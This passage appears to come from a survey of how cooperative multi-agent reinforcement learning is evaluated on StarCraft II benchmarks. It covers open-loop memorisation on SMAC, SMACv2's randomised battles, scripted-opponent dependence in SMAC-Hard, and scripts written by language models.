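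*Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its final SMAC scores as medians in the text but as means with standard deviations in the table's caption. The difference hardly matters for its largest gain, from 65% to 89% on 6h_vs_8z, where the standard deviations are 6 and 3 points. It could matter more on MMM2, where the same two methods score 99.3% and 100%.

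*MAGIC* (2026) reports each algorithm's final win rate over five runs and the area under its learning curve, which reflects both how fast the algorithm learns and how well it ends up performing. The two measures can rank algorithms differently. On MMM2, MAPPO has a slightly higher final win rate than a method called SCIC (81.4% to 80.3%), but SCIC has a slightly larger area (51.8 to 51.5). Both gaps are too small to rank the two methods. *MAGIC*'s lead of almost 30 points over MAPPO on corridor is much harder to attribute to chance.

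Some papers use more careful statistics. *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (2025) uses eight runs and 95% confidence intervals. Its five scenarios include 2s_vs_1sc and 2s3z, where QMIX had already reached win rates of 100% and 99% in 2019, so even good statistics on those two can't show much about the highest win rate an algorithm can reach. *SACHI* (2026), a paper on coordination between agents, uses the interquartile mean and bootstrap intervals that Agarwal and colleagues recommended. It also rescales each task's scores by the best and worst baselines, so the results depend on which baselines it includes.

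*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests a method called LEICA on SMAX, has the most careful analysis of this group. It counts each training run as one observation, however many battles the run's score is based on. To test a difference, it shuffles the algorithm labels among the runs within each task and checks how often a gap as large as the real one appears. It uses a stricter significance threshold to allow for the number of baselines. Its bootstrap resamples tasks as well as runs, so the confidence intervals also reflect the choice of scenarios. LEICA significantly outperforms every outside baseline, but it does not significantly outperform a manual variant of itself when all tasks are combined.

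SMAX makes this kind of study easier because it runs on graphics processors without the commercial game. Singh and colleagues welcomed such environments in 2023 because even SMACv2 still depends on StarCraft II and can require too much computing for the recommended number of runs.

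## 2022 to 2023: policies that win without observing the battle

Running more battles and more training runs makes a win rate more precise but doesn't show which skills it measures. By 2022, algorithms were winning nearly every battle on most of the original scenarios. To test how much of that success depended on observing the battle, Ellis and colleagues trained teams whose networks received only the time step and the agent's identity. On several scenarios, those teams won as often as teams that received the usual observations.

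### Why a repeated battle rewards memorisation

Suppose that a battle always starts in the same state s₀ and that the game has no randomness, so each state and joint action lead to exactly one next state:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ).

A team can replay the actions that each agent on the best possible team took at every step. It then passes through the same states and earns the same return, even though its agents observe nothing. Such a policy is open-loop, whereas a closed-loop policy chooses actions according to what the agents observe.

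Partial observability also stops mattering. An agent normally has to infer where unseen enemies are, but if every battle unfolds the same way, those enemies are in the same places each time.

SMAC comes close to this situation because every battle in a scenario starts identically, with only small variations in weapon cooldowns and enemy behaviour. A Marine ordered to walk east for six steps and then shoot enemy 2 may therefore have it in range in almost every battle. If the enemies started a little further north, the same orders might fail at the first shot.

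A team could therefore appear to have mastered focus fire when it has only learned a sequence of orders that produces focus fire in one battle. How often this can happen depends on how much SMAC's small variations disrupt a fixed sequence, which Ellis and colleagues tested directly.

### The open-loop experiment

*SMACv2: An Improved Benchmark for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compared two versions of MAPPO on SMAC. The closed-loop version received the usual observations plus the time step, while the open-loop version received only the time step and the agent's ID. The paper then tested open-loop QMIX on the scenarios that open-loop MAPPO had not fully solved. Each version had three training runs of 10 million steps.

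| Result | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Open-loop MAPPO was indistinguishable from normal MAPPO | 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane |
| Open-loop teams won a substantial share of battles, but normal teams won far more | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
| Open-loop QMIX performed well | 2c_vs_64zg, MMM2 |
| No open-loop team learned a good policy | 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m |

Ellis and colleagues published these results as learning curves, without a table of final win rates. The plot scales in their supplement give a rough idea of the values. The scale for bane_vs_bane runs from 80% to 100%, so both versions of MAPPO won most of their battles. The highest mark for 5m_vs_6m is 40%, so even normal MAPPO probably lost more than half.

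That is a weak baseline, since Yu, Velu and colleagues had reported 89% for MAPPO on 5m_vs_6m. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the supplement's MAPPO curves show win rates during training, when agents still choose some actions at random. Ellis and colleagues also left out the changes to the observations and central state that had helped MAPPO in 2021.

The four scenarios where open-loop MAPPO matched normal MAPPO are also the four where the simple heuristic of 2019 did best. Basic focus fire is effective in these battles, so it isn't surprising that a fixed sequence of actions can win them. But the heuristic never won on 2c_vs_64zg or MMM2, where open-loop QMIX did well, so a memorised sequence can do much better than a crude rule.

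### What the agents still knew

The open-loop agents still received some information about the battle through the mask of valid actions, which depends on which enemies are alive and within shooting range.

The action mask can be enough for simple reactions. Suppose every agent's network always ranks its actions in the same order: attack enemy 1, attack enemy 2, attack enemy 3, move east. At first no enemy is in range, so the mask rules out all three attacks and each unit moves east. It attacks enemy 1 once that enemy is in range, and switches to enemy 2 when enemy 1 dies. The whole team focuses its fire, although the ranking never changes and no network receives an observation.

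The experiment therefore shows that teams can win without SMAC's observations, but not that they can win without any information about the battle. A stricter version would let agents choose invalid attacks, which would waste their turn.

### How far the criticism reaches

Open-loop teams did significantly worse overall. They failed on corridor and 6h_vs_8z, two of the scenarios that later papers use most to show progress. The open-loop result therefore weakens claims about 2s3z much more than claims about corridor.

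A failed training run doesn't prove that no winning sequence of actions exists. Open-loop MAPPO learned nothing on 2c_vs_64zg, but open-loop QMIX did well there, so a better search might also find a sequence that wins on corridor.

A successful open-loop team does not show that normal agents ignore their observations. On 2s3z, a normal team may respond to every wounded enemy, or it may follow a memorised plan. The win rate doesn't show which, because it is about the same in both cases.

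Finding a winning sequence of actions is also hard. In 2s3z, each living agent has ten possible actions. Five agents acting for up to 120 steps make up to 600 choices, which gives 10⁶⁰⁰ possible sequences before the mask removes invalid attacks. The algorithm has to explore these sequences and work out which agent's actions helped. SMAC can therefore be a useful test of exploration and credit assignment even on scenarios that don't require agents to react.

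SMAC can also test how quickly a team learns. *MA-JEPA* (2026), which trains agents with a learned model of how battles unfold, uses eight of the original scenarios, including 2s3z and 2c_vs_64zg. It trains for only 100,000 steps on 2s_vs_1sc, compared with the 10 million that Ellis and colleagues used. The paper uses SMAC partly because what happens to one agent depends on what its teammates do at the same moment. For example, whether an enemy survives an attack depends on who else is shooting it, even when the starting positions never change.

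### Predicting a team's prospects with everything hidden

In their second test, Ellis and colleagues examined the value estimates of successful QMIX teams. For each scenario, they recorded battles from three trained policies, with 8,192 battles per policy for training and 4,096 for evaluation. They then trained a new network, with the same design as the original, to reproduce the original's estimate of the team's future return at each step.

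The new network received the same battles with some features replaced by zeros. The most extreme version removed all information about the health, shields, positions and last actions of every unit, leaving only how far the battle had progressed. A version with nothing hidden showed how much error came from the training process.

The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error as a percentage of the average value estimate.

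| Scenario | Error with nothing hidden | Error with everything hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| corridor | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| MMM2 | 3.8% | 8% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 4.1% | 8.7% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 5.2% | 12% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 14% | 21% |

The error stayed below 10% on seven of the nine scenarios when everything was hidden. Ellis and colleagues took this as further evidence that the battles vary little and that policies don't need to generalise well.

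Hiding only some features showed which ones carried information. On 2c_vs_64zg, hiding just the enemies' health raised the error from 1.8% to 5.5%. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, hiding either the allies' last actions or their other features had little effect on the error, but hiding both raised it noticeably. Each group could largely replace the other, since a teammate's situation gives a good idea of what it has just done.

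The test is weaker evidence than the open-loop experiment, because predicting how well a battle will go is easier than choosing the actions that make it go well. A team that reacts well to what it observes may produce very similar battles, so their outcomes could be predictable even if the team needs its observations to win.

The errors are also large compared with the effect of a single action. On corridor, the typical error with everything hidden was 0.55 points of return, while killing a Zergling earns 0.70. On 5m_vs_6m, the error was 1.71, while one Marine's shot earns 0.23. A network with errors of this size could predict the general course of the battle and still fail to distinguish a good action from a bad one.

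The gap between the two tests is clearest on the corridor map, where the network could predict the team's prospects to within about 8% without seeing any features, but open-loop policies failed completely.

### Randomising the battle

Ellis and colleagues built SMACv2 so that no fixed sequence could work. It keeps the scripted opponent but changes three things about the battles.

The first change is that teams are chosen at random. Each scenario uses three types of unit from one faction. For each place in a team, two of the types each have a 45% chance of being picked, and the third has a 10% chance.

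| Faction | Common units (45% each) | Rare unit (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | Stalker, Zealot | Colossus |
| Terran | Marine, Marauder | Medivac |
| Zerg | Zergling, Hydralisk | Baneling |

The SMACv2 repository's documentation explains why the third unit type is rare. Medivacs can only heal, so too many of them lead to strange, very long battles, while Colossi are so strong that they would decide the fight by themselves. When the armies are the same size, both sides get the same types. In unequal battles, the enemy gets extra units drawn with the same probabilities.

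The starting positions also vary, with two layouts equally likely by default. In the first, the game scatters the allies over one side of the map and places the enemies in mirror-image positions on the other. In the second, the allies start in the middle with enemies along the four diagonals.

Finally, the units' real sight and attack ranges replace SMAC's uniform ones, apart from the minimum attack range for melee units.

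An agent therefore doesn't know before the battle what kind of unit it will control or where it will start. To help it adapt, the designers added its map coordinates and the direction of its field of view to its observation. They also fixed the reward bug that let a team earn points when enemies regained health.

There are 15 scenarios, five for each faction: 5 against 5, 10 against 10, 20 against 20, 10 against 11 and 20 against 23. Training and test battles come from the same random process, so a test measures whether a team can handle new battles of a familiar kind, not how it would cope with unfamiliar units or different odds.

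### Which changes made the battles harder

Ellis and colleagues trained MAPPO, QMIX and an open-loop version of MAPPO for 10 million steps on every SMACv2 scenario. The open-loop version failed to learn a good policy on any of them, even where standard MAPPO and QMIX had high win rates. This is the strongest evidence that the redesign worked, because the open-loop agents had the same kind of information that had been enough to win on 2s3z.

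QMIX generally did better than MAPPO, especially in the Protoss scenarios with 20 units against 20 and 10 against 11, although MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training ended. Win rates were roughly even when the armies were equal and very low when the enemy had extra units, particularly at 20 against 23. Zerg battles were the hardest. Larger teams did not make the task noticeably harder. Each result comes from three training runs with tests of 20 battles, so only large differences are meaningful.

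To find the source of the difficulty, they removed the changes one at a time in the five-unit scenarios. With fixed starting positions, MAPPO won close to 100% of its battles. Using a single type of unit also made most battles considerably easier. The real sight and attack ranges had only a small effect.

Some of the remaining success depended on how the scripted opponent behaved. Battles were easier for all-melee teams than for teams of ranged units, because the scripted army tends to chase aggressively and the allies could lure it out of position.

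The feature-hiding test also gave different results on SMACv2. On the five-unit scenarios, hiding all the features raised the error from 6% to 18% for Protoss, from 9% to 24% for Terran and from 16% to 33% for Zerg. The increases were 12 to 18 percentage points, compared with at most 7 on the original scenarios. In relative terms, however, the error grew two- to threefold on SMACv2 but fourfold on the original scenario 2c_vs_64zg.

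### Information that only a teammate has

Random battles force agents to use their observations, but not necessarily to learn from each other. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful when one agent lacks information it needs and a teammate has it. The first agent could then learn from its teammate's behaviour, for example by seeing it suddenly retreat from an enemy that the first agent can't see.

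They thought that SMAC rarely required this, because agents learn to stay close together and so all see much the same thing. The need for memory was also not SMACv2's main difficulty, since agents without memory did significantly worse but could still learn reasonable policies.

They therefore added a harder version, the extended partial observability challenge, which hides some enemies from agents that are close enough to see them. It works as follows:

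1. The first agent to see an enemy always observes it normally.
2. For each of the other agents, the environment makes a random draw with probability p of success.
3. An agent whose draw succeeds can observe that enemy whenever it is in range. An agent whose draw fails can't observe it at all.
4. If the first observer dies, the next agent to come within sight of the enemy is sure to see it, and the others get a new draw.

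Setting p = 1 gives ordinary SMACv2, while at p = 0 only one agent at a time can observe each enemy. With p = 0.5 and five living agents, an average of three can observe it, and there is a 6% chance that only the first observer can.

The mask of valid actions could undermine this version too, because it shows agents which enemies are close enough to attack. Ellis and colleagues therefore ran experiments with and without the mask.

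Later work has tried to measure whether agents use such information. Both of the following studies used SMAX, the fast imitation of SMAC, so their results may not carry over exactly to StarCraft II. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) found that agents with memory did much better than agents without it on five-unit battles in the style of SMACv2. They also calculated how much knowing an agent's current observation or its memory reduces uncertainty about its action, a quantity called mutual information. It was 22% of the theoretical maximum for the observation and 33% for the memory.

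They considered this dependence only moderate compared with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, where the figures were 69% and 32%. But the figures for memory are almost identical in the two games, so nearly all of the difference comes from the current observation.

The same group went on to audit 37 tasks. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, tested nine SMAX maps based on the original SMAC and three based on SMACv2. To detect private information, they measured how much agent i's history and observation help predict agent j's action, beyond what j's own history and observation already reveal:

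I(τⁱ, oⁱ; uʲ | τʲ, oʲ).

If this quantity is zero, agent i has no extra information about what j will do. A map counted as positive if the value for at least one agent, under at least one tested algorithm, was higher than the average after the agents' actions were shuffled.

Six of the nine older maps met this test, as did two of the three newer ones, or 67% in each group. Tessera and colleagues concluded that the redesign may not have increased the flow of information between agents as intended. Three maps are too few to be sure, since one different result would have changed the newer group's share to 33% or 100%. In addition, the measure detects statistical links, which don't show that an agent needed the information to win.

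In the same audit, memory improved performance on all 12 SMAX maps. This is compatible with the open-loop results on SMAC, because an agent can benefit from memory even when it doesn't need observations. For example, a network can use memory to count the steps since the battle began and follow a timed plan, which it could otherwise do only if its observation included a clock.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

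Win rates on SMACv2 still have room for large improvements. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports the following average win rates, in percent, after 10 million training steps.

| Scenario | MACA | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 79 | 57 | 54 |
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 74 | 51 | 58 |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 63 | 42 | 38 |
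| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 76 | 53 | 38 |
| Terran, 10 against 10 | 75 | 40 | 35 |
| Zerg, 10 against 10 | 63 | 40 | 22 |

MACA evaluates each agent's action on its own, as part of the whole team's actions, and together with the actions of closely linked teammates. It averages 72% on these six scenarios, against 47% for MAPPO. On the five original SMAC scenarios in the same paper, the averages are 97% and 91%. The gap is much larger on the newer benchmark, partly because MAPPO was already near the maximum on the old one.

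The paper also tested whether MACA's larger critic network explained the gain. A version with that network but only the whole-team comparison won 56% of battles in the 10-against-10 Protoss scenario, compared with 53% for MAPPO and 76% for MACA. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from how MACA assigns credit.

In 2026, Yu and colleagues tested MAGIC on one SMACv2 scenario, Protoss 5 against 5. MAGIC won 67% of battles, MAPPO 48% and QMIX 37%. MAPPO's score on this scenario differs by 9 points between this paper and the MACA paper, so MACA's 12-point lead over MAGIC doesn't show that it is better by that much. Compared with MAPPO in the same paper, MACA gained 23 points and MAGIC 19. QMIX trailed MAPPO here, though it usually matched or beat MAPPO in the original SMACv2 experiments.

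A high score on SMACv2 is better evidence of reactive play than the same score on 2s3z, because the open-loop policy failed on every SMACv2 scenario. But a 79% win rate on SMACv2 is harder to compare with perfect play. Some random starts may be impossible to win, especially when the enemy surrounds the team, so the best achievable win rate could be below 100%.

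## 2023 to 2025: how much a win rate depends on the scripted opponent

SMACv2 randomised the armies and their starting positions but kept a scripted enemy. Michalski and colleagues examined that enemy because they had to copy it for SMAClite, and they concluded that StarCraft II's computer player never gives the enemy army any orders.

### One order in the map file

In 2019, Samvelyan and colleagues wrote that the game's built-in AI centrally controlled the enemy army, using "carefully handcrafted non-learned heuristics" and playing at the "very difficult" level. Michalski and colleagues doubted this because the enemy units behaved so simply. They tested the enemy on MMM2, 2c_vs_64zg and corridor against allied agents that picked actions at random. They kept the random seed constant, so any difference between battles had to come from the enemy.

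First they switched between the difficulty levels. The enemy behaved exactly the same way each time, and the rewards matched to at least the tenth decimal place. Then they removed the computer player from the game, so nobody controlled the enemy units. The behaviour and the rewards still didn't change.

At the start of the battle, a script in the map file orders every enemy unit to attack-move to a certain point, usually where the allied units start. The units guard that point once they arrive. They receive no other orders, and their automatic behavior determines everything else they do, including which targets they attack.

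The heuristics in the 2019 description therefore exist, but they belong to individual units, and no commander coordinates them. The result also suggests that the SMAC paper's sentence about difficulty was missing a "not". On these three maps, at least, the rule against changing the difficulty level has no effect. Agents that act at random probably lose quickly, so the test could have missed an order that the computer player gives only late in a long battle.

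### Enemies that stop and wait

Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024) observed in *SMAC-Hard* that some enemy units reach the agents' starting point, find nobody to attack and stay there because they have carried out their order. A team can therefore hide at first and then kill the idle units one by one. Deng and colleagues report that many trained teams win 3s5z_vs_3s6z this way, and they show a battle in which three Zealots stand idle at the starting point. They don't count how often this happens, so the share of wins that depend on it is unknown.

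The same order probably explains why the Zerglings on corridor stood waiting after they had killed the decoys.

This weakness differs from memorisation. No open-loop team learned a good policy on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, so winning there seems to require information about the battle. But even when agents observe the battle closely and coordinate well, their win rate can still depend on the enemy not searching for them.

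### Training against a random mix

Deng and colleagues then tested how much the enemy's tactics matter. On 10m_vs_11m, they trained QMIX and MAPPO against three opponents. The first focused its fire on the nearest Marine, the second on the Marine with the least health, and the third chose one of these two scripts at random. Training lasted two million steps, with five runs per algorithm and 32 battles per test.

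Both algorithms reached perfect or near-perfect win rates against either script alone. Against the random mix, QMIX won 36.9% of battles and MAPPO won 39.4%. That is 59 and 63 wins in 160 battles, a negligible difference.

A wounded Marine should react in opposite ways to the two scripts. If the enemy attacks the nearest target, the Marine should step back so that a healthier teammate takes the fire. If the enemy attacks the weakest target, the Marine should move forward and draw fire while its teammates shoot. Against the mix, the agents must first work out which script they face, and the scripts may look similar until a unit is wounded.

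That difficulty can't fully explain the low scores. A team that mastered one script and lost every battle against the other would still win about 50% against an even mix. Both algorithms did worse than that, so neither had mastered even one script. Both improved with more training in the main SMAC-Hard experiments on the same map, where QMIX's win rate rose from 36% after two million steps to 68% after ten million, and MAPPO's rose from 38% to 57%.

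The full benchmark uses all 23 SMAC maps. Language models helped write its opponent scripts, and by default each script on a map is equally likely to control the enemy. After ten million steps of training against these scripts, the average win rate over the 23 maps was 58% for QMIX and 57% for MAPPO.

### Old policies against new scripts

Deng and colleagues also trained four algorithms against the original SMAC enemy for ten million steps, then tested the policies against the new scripts without further training. All four had a win rate of zero on 12 of the 23 scenarios. The average win rates over all 23 were 12% for QMIX, 11% for MAPPO, 8% for QPLEX and 5% for HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO.

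The table shows QMIX's win rates, in percent, on ten scenarios. The first column of results comes from two million training steps, and the other two from ten million.

| Scenario | Trained and tested on the original enemy | Trained and tested on the new scripts | Trained on the original enemy, tested on the new scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 98 | 99 | 1 |
| MMM | 98 | 99 | 0 |
| so_many_baneling | 97 | 96 | 0 |
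| 10m_vs_11m | 95 | 68 | 0 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 92 | 79 | 62 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 99 | 99 | 34 |
| 3s_vs_4z | 99 | 79 | 75 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 78 | 34 | 53 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| 2m_vs_1z | 99 | 0 | 0 |

The clearest exceptions to the collapse are the battles of Stalkers against Zealots. On 3s_vs_4z, QMIX won 75% of battles, QPLEX 51% and MAPPO 45%, while HAPPO won none. Deng and colleagues attribute these results to kiting. Kiting works whichever Stalker the script makes a Zealot chase, so it depends more on the units than on the opponent's script.

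They also explain why the policies did worse on the easier 3s_vs_3z. Three Stalkers can beat three Zealots by attacking aggressively, so the agents may never learn the strict kiting they need against four or five. QPLEX's transfer scores fit this explanation well, rising from 36% against three Zealots to 51% against four and 86% against five. MAPPO's rose from 41% to 45% and 54%, but QMIX did best against four. HAPPO may never have learned to kite well, since it won only 21% of battles against the original enemy on 3s_vs_5z after two million steps. The explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known. Measuring how much each team kited would test it.

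### Poor skill or a changed task

Deng and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned opportunistic tactics that worked against one opponent, not robust skills. A defender of SMAC could reply that the test was unfair because the opponent script is part of the Dec-POMDP, so changing the script creates a new problem. The algorithms maximised their return against one opponent, as the task required, and their training didn't reward them for preparing for others.

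This reply is valid for the claim that an algorithm learns to coordinate better than QMIX against a given enemy, since failure against other enemies doesn't refute that. But it doesn't justify the broader claim that the agents have learned micromanagement, because a player who can focus fire should not go from winning 98% of three-on-three Marine fights to winning 1% when the enemy changes.

A transfer score also means little unless a team can beat the new enemy. On 3m, MMM and so_many_baneling, QMIX won at least 96% of battles after training on the new scripts, so the same units could win and the old policies lacked something that training could teach. On 27m_vs_30m and 2m_vs_1z, even teams trained on the new scripts won almost no battles, so a transfer score of zero on those maps doesn't show that skill failed to transfer.

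On 3s_vs_5z, however, QMIX and QPLEX won more often if they had never trained on the new scripts (53% and 86%) than if they had (34% and 50%). Training against the original enemy seems to have worked better for these two algorithms. MAPPO won more often after training on the new scripts (94%) than without it (54%). A low score after mixed training can therefore reflect a failure to learn from varied opponents as well as a hard battle.

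SMAC-Hard changes the game setup as well as the enemy's tactics. Deng and colleagues converted the maps to two-player mode, disabled the default attack order and sent both sides' commands to the game in parallel. They found that the enemy Zealot's targeting on 2m_vs_1z had changed too. In the original, the Zealot turns on whichever Marine is attacking it, so two Marines can win by taking turns to shoot. In SMAC-Hard, it keeps chasing the same Marine, which has to keep running while the other shoots. All five algorithms they trained on this version scored zero after ten million steps, although the original is one of the easiest scenarios.

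Running the original attack order inside the new two-player environment would show how much these technical changes matter. If the old policies still won nearly every battle, the new tactics would explain the collapse. The published results don't include this control.

SMAClite gives some idea of how sensitive policies are to such changes. Michalski and colleagues trained teams in SMAClite, their own environment, and moved them to SMAC without further training. The units, the scenario and the enemy's single order were nominally the same, but the mean return fell from 20.0 to 9.0 on 3s5z and from 20.3 to 4.5 on corridor. It stayed about the same only on bane_vs_bane, at 19.1 before and 19.8 after. SMAClite doesn't simulate attack animations, and StarCraft II's Zerglings are better at surrounding a line of Zealots. Small differences in how units move and shoot can therefore greatly reduce a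 policy's return even if the enemy's order stays the same.

### Changing only the enemy

*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* offers a cleaner test because all its battles take place in one environment, SMAX, and only the enemy's strategy and the initial distance between the armies vary. It uses 63 strategies and 189 combinations of strategy and distance, and keeps some combinations out of training.

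MAPPO and QMIX won nearly every game against SMAX's default enemy, but their win rates fell sharply against modified strategies. The drop supports the main finding of SMAC-Hard, since training and testing used the same game engine.

Training on several enemies reduced the problem but didn't solve it. The paper compared three sizes of training set on five scenarios, with eight runs per scenario. The table gives the average win rates in percent.

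| Combinations in training | Combinations held out | MAPPO, seen | MAPPO, unseen | QMIX, seen | QMIX, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 76 | 67 | 64 | 62 |
| 10 | 5 | 54 | 20 | 58 | 17 |
| 30 | 10 | 54 | 17 | 52 | 23 |
| Average of the three | | 61 | 35 | 58 | 34 |

The teams that trained on more enemies did not do better against unseen ones. This doesn't prove variety is useless, because the three rows use different held-out enemies, and those in the first row may be easier or more like the training set.

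The paper gave MAPPO an extra network that uses the agents' past observations and actions to infer which enemy they face. This raised the average win rate against unseen enemies only from 35% to 40%. LEICA, the paper's own method, also rewards agents for actions likely to influence how the enemy moves and attacks next, and it reached 60%.

Transfer can be much better on small maps. *SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) extended SMAC-Hard with enemy teams trained with algorithms such as QMIX and VDN, and tested its method on opponents not seen in training. The method's median win rates were 89% on 3m, 98% on 2s3z and 86% on 3s_vs_3z. A version that did not try to infer the opponent's strategy did almost as well, with 87%, 92% and 87%.

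But varied opponents don't guarantee such results. In the same experiments, an older method called LIAM, which also models opponents, rarely beat the unseen teams on 3s_vs_3z. All three maps have small, equal armies, so the high scores may not extend to larger, uneven battles such as corridor.

### New methods on mixed opponents

Other researchers have adopted SMAC-Hard to train agents. In *MARPO*, Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026) changed MAPPO so that each policy update also takes the following action into account and the clipping limits adjust during training. They trained and tested on the mixed scripts for ten million steps and averaged the win rate over the last two million.

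| Scenario | MARPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 100.0 | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| 3s5z | 87.2 | 71.0 | 34.9 |
| 2s_vs_1sc | 94.8 | 85.2 | 61.4 |
| 3s_vs_4z | 97.0 | 97.8 | 75.8 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 74.3 | 53.0 | 65.2 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 97.4 | 97.3 | 69.7 |

MARPO scored 21 points higher than MAPPO on 10m_vs_11m and 16 points higher on 3s5z, but gained nothing on 3s_vs_4z or 2c_vs_64zg, where MAPPO was already near the maximum. The MAPPO and QMIX scores on 10m_vs_11m are within four points of those Deng and colleagues reported. Baseline scores on the original SMAC often differ by more than that between papers.

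Because the same scripts appear in training and testing, these scores measure how well a team handles a range of scripts it has trained against, not how well it handles new ones. An average over several scripts can also hide poor performance against one of them. With two equally likely scripts, a win rate of 74% could come from winning 74% of battles against each, or 100% against one and 48% against the other. Reporting a separate win rate for each script would distinguish these cases without requiring more battles.

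*Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its method on three of the mixed-opponent maps and adds "_Hard" to their names. The label is useful because scores on 5m_vs_6m_Hard and 5m_vs_6m are not comparable, even though the armies are the same.

### Algorithms against each other

In *StarCraft+*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let learning algorithms control both armies. Their environment, SC2BA (StarCraft II battle arena), has two modes. In paired mode, two teams learn at the same time by fighting each other. In mixed mode, one team learns while the game picks its enemy for each battle from nine fixed opponents: eight trained teams and the built-in script.

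In paired mode, eight algorithms trained against one another for ten million steps on seven scenarios with equal armies. Win rates rose and fell as each side adapted to the other. For most of the training, DOP, a policy-gradient method, led on four scenarios and QMIX led on two.

These win rates mean something different from SMAC's. One team's victory is the other's defeat, and neither wins if time runs out, so the average over all pairings can't exceed 50%, however well the teams play. If two teams improve at the same pace, their win rates stay the same. Adding a weak algorithm to the group raises everyone else's average. Readers can interpret a 60% score only if they know who the opponents were and how long they trained.

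SMAC's single scripted enemy makes scores comparable, but they still depend on that enemy.

A test on 5m_vs_6m shows how much the choice of opponent can matter. Li and colleagues gave the six Marines to COMA, the weakest algorithm in the equal battles, and the five Marines to each algorithm in turn. Almost all failed, including DOP. A well-tuned QMIX had won 90% of its games against the scripted enemy on the same map. Five Marines can beat the script's six because the script fights poorly, and they may lose that advantage against even a weak learning algorithm.

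Some of the failures on 5m_vs_6m may come from SC2BA's reward and not from COMA's play. SC2BA penalises teams for the damage they take, their own deaths, defeats and draws. Such penalties may discourage teams from fighting, as in the *UneVEn* experiments.

In mixed mode, DOP's win rate reached about 80% on average over ten scenarios, but no algorithm exceeded 50% on 5m_vs_6m. The win rates fluctuated less than in paired mode because the nine opponents didn't change during training.

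To find out which kind of training produces the strongest teams, Li and colleagues then set teams from both SC2BA modes against teams trained only on the built-in script. The SC2BA teams won more often, and paired-mode teams did slightly better than mixed-mode teams. Training length could explain the second result, since Li and colleagues recommended ten million steps for paired mode and only two million for mixed mode. The mixed-mode teams may also have had an advantage over the script-trained teams, because their fixed training opponents included policies also trained on the script. If the test used those same policies, the mixed-mode teams had already faced their opponents.

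## 2024 to 2026: scripts written by language models and judged over ten battles

All the teams described so far learned by playing, usually for millions of steps. Since 2024, some of the SMAC-Hard researchers have instead had language models write the policy as a Python program. *LLM-SMAC* (Deng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that such programs won every test battle on 17 of the 23 scenarios. But each test had only ten battles, and the method keeps rewriting a program until a test goes well.

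### How a script is written and revised

The first version of this work appeared in 2024. A 2025 version, SMAC-R1, added a smaller language model trained on the resulting scripts. The original method works in rounds, with the same large DeepSeek model acting as planner, coder and critic:

1. The planner receives a description of the map and the units, including figures from Liquipedia. It proposes up to three tactics and the conditions for using each.
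2. The coder turns the plan into a script for python-sc2, a package for programming StarCraft II bots.
3. The script plays ten battles. If it crashes, its win rate counts as zero.
4. The critic receives the script with its results or error messages. It recommends either improving the code or changing the tactic.

Before the first battle on 10m_vs_11m, the planner's instructions give both armies' starting points and explain that the enemy will advance towards the allied one, attacking along the way. Michalski and colleagues found this same order in the map file. Trained agents have to learn the enemy's behaviour by fighting it.

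Deng and colleagues call the scripts "open-loop" because the language model plans everything before the battle. The scripts are closed-loop in the sense Ellis and colleagues used, since they check the units' positions, health and cooldowns at every step and react to them.

### Damage figures when every battle is lost

The critic receives the number of wins and the averages for score, damage dealt, damage taken on health and damage absorbed by shields. The damage figures are most useful early on, when scripts may lose every battle.

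Suppose two scripts fail on 5m_vs_6m, where the six enemy Marines have 270 hit points in total.

| | Wins | Damage dealt | Damage taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script A | 0 of 10 | 60 | 225 |
| Script B | 0 of 10 | 240 | 225 |

Scripts A and B both have a win rate of zero and lost all five Marines in every battle. Script A removed less than a quarter of the enemy's health, so its tactic probably needs replacing. Script B came within 30 hit points of winning, so a small change might be enough for it to win. A third script that dealt 60 points of damage and took 60 probably ran away until time expired.

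Damage dealt can also be higher for the worse script, because shields recharge. In 3s_vs_5z, a script that kills four of the five Zealots deals at least 600 points of damage, but another could deal 800 without killing any. The planner's instructions include the number of survivors on each side, which would reveal the difference. The critic's results in the published example omit this number, and the critic is instructed to suggest changes that kill more enemies and cause more damage.

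That example comes from 2s_vs_1sc, where two Stalkers attack a Spine Crawler.

| Average per battle | First script | Revised script |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Score | 227.5 | 350.0 |
| Damage dealt | 280 | 331 |
| Damage taken on health | 141 | 115 |
| Damage absorbed by shields | 171 | 405 |

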